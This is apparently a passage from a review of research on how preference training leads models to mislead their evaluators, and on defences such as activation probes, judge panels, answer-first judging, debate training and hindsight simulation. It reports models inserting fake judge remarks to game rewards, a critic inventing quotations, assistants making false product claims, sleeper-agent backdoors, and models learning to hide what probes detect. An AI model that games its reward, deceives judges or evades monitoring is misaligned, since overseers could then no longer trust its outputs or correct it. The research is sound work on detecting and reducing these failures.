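In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B failed at easy questions or answered questions that were too hard for them. The examples show that such failures continued into late 2024, but they are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the failures occur. They also involve no human evaluators.

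*Machine Bullshit* tests GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more systematically with a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between a model's belief in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An index of 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that they are unrelated. The two models scored 0.987 and 0.952.

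Those high scores are hard to interpret because the test used only cases where the truth was unfavourable to the product. If a model's beliefs hardly vary from case to case, its claims have little to correlate with, and the index can approach 1 for that reason alone. The paper's table also lists correlations of −0.13 and −0.48, which would give indices of 0.87 and 0.52. The published indices fit correlations a tenth of that size, so a decimal point is probably misplaced. The controlled comparison on the Marketplace is more informative because the truth did vary there, and RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

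The newest model in these five studies is o3-mini, from early 2025, and most are older. Models have since improved so much, particularly at arithmetic and school mathematics, that the old error rates are a poor guide to current ones. Lower error rates don't show whether people's ability to spot the remaining mistakes has kept pace. To measure that, a developer would need to have people judge its model's answers from before and after preference training, on questions hard enough that both versions get some wrong, and publish the false positive rates. Outsiders can run the same test only if the developer also releases the version from before preference training.

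### Where the studies agree and clash

These five studies support parts of the 2024 experiment's explanation. None replicates the experiment, because none measured people's false positive rate before and after RLHF.

These studies agree most clearly that optimising for a favourable verdict helped false claims when whoever gave the reward couldn't see the facts. The shopper couldn't see the product table, the traveller couldn't see the failed booking, and the judge of a single adviser couldn't read the story. Judges became more accurate when something made up for the missing facts, such as an opposing debater or, for the helpful prover, the known answer to each problem. This fits Chandna and colleagues' argument that the missing passages drove the reading results. It also supports the original team's reply that such blind spots are a normal feature of human oversight, since two of the three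 settings resemble ordinary commercial uses of a chatbot.

The studies seem to disagree about rewarding correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every test, students' confidence tracked correctness better, but Kirchner's contractors judged less accurately as the prover was trained on correct answers. This may be partly because Kirchner's team at OpenAI kept training until the solutions were barely readable. The evaluators may also have made different mistakes. In the 2024 reading control, arguments became unconvincing and people often chose "unsure", even for right answers. If the contractors reacted the same way, training on correctness made them too sceptical rather than too trusting.

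Zhou and colleagues add that tuning can change how many wrong answers people accept simply by changing how often a released chatbot answers instead of declining. The 2024 experiment excluded this cause by design, because its reading policy had to choose one of two options.

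## Detecting and reducing the effect

A model's internal state might show that its answer is wrong even when people miss the error. Wen and colleagues looked for such signs in the model they had trained with RLHF. They used a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to deceive, but it did little better than chance on theirs.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and outputs a score for some property, such as whether the model is misbehaving.

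Researchers at Anthropic built a probe for "sleeper agents", the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded the model's activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", recorded them again with "no", and measured the activations for new text against the difference. They needed no examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code to build the probe.

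Researchers usually measure a probe by AUROC, the AUC used earlier for AI judges. Here it is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. The probe reached 99.3% on the sleeper agents' programs. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple probe with a small neural network, tried many layers and training settings, and reported the best result. Picking the best of many settings makes a probe look better than it is, so its failure even then is convincing, at least for probes built from such generic questions.

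One possible reason is that sleeper agents are unusually easy to detect. They have two modes, and Anthropic found that their activations clearly encode whether a prompt will trigger the bad one. A model trained with RLHF has no trigger and probably writes correct and incorrect programs in much the same way.

The model also may not represent its wrong answers as wrong. Chandna and colleagues found that on the reading task, the model rarely had enough of the passage to know the answer. On the programming task, the model could earn the reward without telling right programs from wrong ones.

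Or the information may be there, but a question about being helpful or dangerous doesn't bring it out. Two later studies trained probes directly on correctness. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations after it had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. Their probes predicted whether the answer would be right, including on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the model's stated confidence. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for 444 programming problems, after correcting for prompt length, which partly predicts failure on its own.

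These probes read the model's state before it answers, so they can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed on a question. Two different answers to the same question would get the same score. The score could still help an evaluator decide which answers to check more carefully. But *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal state looks the same when it recalls a false "fact" as when it recalls a true one. If so, a probe would miss the errors that come from false recall.

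Newer probes have a narrower target. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) aim to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This excludes statements that are misleading but true. They count a model as believing something if its context clearly states it, if the model itself states it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if its training required the model to learn it.

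By this definition, the shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* told a knowing falsehood whenever it claimed that a product had a feature its table listed as missing. A reading model that guessed its answer from the first tenth of a passage wasn't telling a knowing falsehood, because nothing it had read contradicted the answer. So even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would have missed many of the answers that misled people in 2024.

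Probes can also miss models that rationalise their behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that probes caught a model trained to be hostile but almost entirely missed one that had also learned to justify its hostility as protecting the user. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. When a hint made a model switch its answer and argue for the new one, a probe identified the motivated reasoning even though an AI monitor that read the written reasoning found nothing wrong.

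Running a probe takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's activations, and the newer kinds also need many labelled examples. Using the probe's score as a training reward is riskier because the model may learn to hide what the probe detects, as Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. None of these studies tested whether a probe's warnings help people reject wrong answers.

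### Why more judges don't help much

If nobody can reliably find the misleading answers afterwards, the alternative is to stop rewarding them, which requires a better judge. Using several judges did not solve the problem when Zhou tried a panel of three AI judges from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, the smallest increase in three runs.

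A panel of judges works well only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of wrong answers. But suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge still accepts half overall, but all three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, all three accept about 73%.

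Zhou proves a general version of this. Making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the share that the panel accepts, as long as all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks and an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

In Zhou's data, overlapping mistakes only partly explain why the panel accepted wrong answers. After training, each judge was so easy to fool that three judges making independent mistakes would still have agreed to accept 47% of wrong answers, compared with the panel's actual 55%. Overlap mattered more before training, when independent judges would have accepted 24% and the panel accepted 44%.

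Training the policy against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by a larger judge, which took no part in the training, from 56% to 85%.

Letting the judge reason for longer isn't a full solution either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with a stronger reference judge, while policies trained against ordinary judges did not. But the former group got those scores by writing adversarial outputs, which also did well on a widely used benchmark.

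### A judge that answers first

Zhou got the judge to accept far fewer wrong answers by making it commit to its own answer before using the policy's. When instructed only to recompute the solution and reject if in doubt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then left the policy's answer in view but made the judge first write "My answer:" followed by its own result, and the false positive rate dropped to 1.2%.

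As explained earlier, a judge that works independently can't have a false positive rate above its own error rate. This judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems, so its limit is about 7%. Its false positive rate under the first instruction was 71.9%, ten times that limit, so it cannot have been recomputing independently. Zhou concludes that the displayed answer had drawn the judge's working towards the same result.

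The comparison used 128 questions with roughly 100 wrong answers, so 1.2% amounts to about one answer. A larger test on 1,319 questions supports the result. The same judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after the policy's training. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The better reward prevented the false approvals, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

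The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In the main experiment, the judge was far more capable than the policy only because Zhou had switched off the policy's reasoning. A developer with a judge that was right 93% of the time could use the judge's answers instead of the policy's.

Answering first helps less on harder problems. When judges picked the best of 16 programs, answering first cut the gap between approval and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It widened the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

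A program must also be able to compare the judge's answer with the policy's, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. Solving a problem also takes longer than judging an answer. In one of Zhou's replications, the judge could use up to 2,048 tokens to solve a problem, compared with 256 for an ordinary verdict.

Zhou didn't test the method on people. In the 2024 reading task, evaluators using it would have chosen an option based on the passage before reading the argument. This would have protected them from a persuasive argument, but they would have had to find the answer themselves in three minutes.

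### Training with a critic

When the judge can't solve a problem alone, a more capable model can point out mistakes. Debate is based on this idea, and Kenton and colleagues turned it into a training method. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

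Each round of training went as follows:

1. In the role of "Alice", the policy reasons in private and then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. In the role of "Bob", the same policy reads the problem and the solution, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, and Bob's is the share against. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
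5. Training adjusts the policy in both roles. The judge never changes, and nobody uses the answer key except to measure the results.

After training, developers would keep only Alice's first solution from the debate. Bob exists only to make the reward more accurate.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against the judge without a critic. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The policy learned to insert remarks made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

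With the critic, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly constant for much longer. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the true answers.

The two-point gain is small, and it comes from four runs with the critic, three without, and one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to find each peak, which a developer without one couldn't do. The difference after the peak matters more in practice. Accuracy fell in the runs without a critic and held steady in the runs with one, so a developer who trained for too long would have lost much less accuracy with a critic.

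The method worked only with a limit on how much Bob could write. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge preferred long text, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake.

Even with the limits, Bob was not an honest critic. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and late in training Bob rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Bob's critiques used bold type and capitals, and some dwelt on trivial ambiguities in the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Developers would discard Bob's critiques but keep the model that learned to write them. Kenton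 and colleagues leave the effects on persuasion and deception to future work.

They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues with a similar design. The critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, but the solutions still became more accurate. Such objections make a judge reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems in that study were too easy, since both the policy and the judge could already handle most of them before training.

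Two simpler changes made the results worse. Splitting solutions into short numbered steps lowered accuracy. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led the policy to exploit the judge faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. The second result is relevant to RLHF because reward models usually learn from such comparisons, though the judge here was an AI model.

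Debate can make up for some of a judge's weaknesses, but not all. Adding a rebuttal by Alice made the weakened judge almost as accurate as the normal judge with a single critique. But in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) held debates without training on them and found that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

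No people judged the debates in the DeepMind experiment, and earlier studies with human judges had mixed results, according to Kenton and colleagues' summary. In two 2022 studies where people debated QuALITY questions, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a 2023 study, debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. The most favourable result came from the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, in which people judged better with two AI debaters than with one adviser.

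Debate training is also slower. Kenton and colleagues had to quarter the learning rate to keep two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems.

### Feedback after the consequences

A critic helps the judge find mistakes in the text. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang and colleagues, instead delays the judgement until the mistake has had consequences. The shopping assistants in *Machine Bullshit* came from the same project.

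In ordinary RLHF, a shopper rates the assistant at the end of the conversation. The rating depends on what the shopper expects from the purchase, and the assistant can raise those expectations by making false claims. In RLHS, the shopper decides what to buy, and a second model then simulates the outcome, such as a television that lacks 8K resolution. The shopper rates the assistant after seeing that outcome.

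What the assistant said affects the simulation only through what the shopper chose to do, so exaggerating can't make the simulated television any better. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. That is true of exaggeration, but an assistant could still learn to steer shoppers towards products that the simulator overrates.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shoppers and gave all the ratings used in training, for the ordinary version as well as the new one. Liang and colleagues then tested the two assistants on 200 people, who each tried to buy a product that met a given requirement:

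| | Rated at once | Rated after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 (ordinary) | 3.74 | 2.65 |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision (ordinary) | – | 64% |
| Share who regretted their decision (RLHS) | – | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. People's immediate satisfaction was significantly related to how well the purchase served them with the RLHS assistant, but not with the ordinary one.

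Liang and colleagues also scored each decision from −1, for a product that didn't meet the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that did. Buying nothing scored 0. The average was −0.16 with the ordinary assistant, which is worse than buying nothing, and 0.43 with the RLHS assistant. This is the strongest evidence from human participants for any of the training changes discussed here, though it covers only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance.

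The method suits decisions whose results are easy to simulate. The researchers had defined every product's features, so the simulated outcome could reveal facts the shopper had lacked during the conversation. A wrong answer about a short story has no such outcome, and for a program, simulating the consequences mostly means running good tests. The method also requires a second model to simulate an outcome for every conversation, or a long wait if a company uses real outcomes instead.

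### Helping the people who judge

The remaining option is to help evaluators without changing the training. Giving them more time should work in principle, since untimed readers supplied the gold labels for the reading task. Carefully checking 250 answers at about 15 minutes per passage would take more than 60 hours, compared with 12.5 hours at three minutes each. Nobody appears to have measured how evaluators' false positive rate after RLHF changes with the time allowed.

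Providing sources made people rely less on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but people rarely checked the links in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Automatic verification, like the tool that marked genuine quotations for Khan's judges, doesn't require people to check sources themselves. It would have exposed the invented quotations of 2024, but not the real quotation in which a Belphin claims to come from beyond the stars.

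For programs, the equivalent is a supply of good tests. A few tests drawn at random from the full set would probably have caught badly broken programs like those described earlier, but they are much less likely to catch a program that is almost correct. A program that fails one test out of 34 would pass three random ones 91% of the time. A developer who already has a full set of tests can train on it directly, as Wen and colleagues did in their control run.

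AI-written critiques could help where no tests exist. Wen and colleagues list critiques among several ways researchers have developed to help evaluators, along with breaking tasks into parts and generating test cases. They point out that most of this work did not test the methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that RLHF seems to produce. A model can write a critique in seconds, but evaluators have to use some of their limited time to read it.

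A critic that recognises a mistake may still fail to convince anyone. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic, Bob, in two ways. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but progressed slowly when rewarded for getting the AI judge to reach the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy. A person with three minutes to search a passage might be easier to convince, but would also have to work out whether the critic had found a real mistake.
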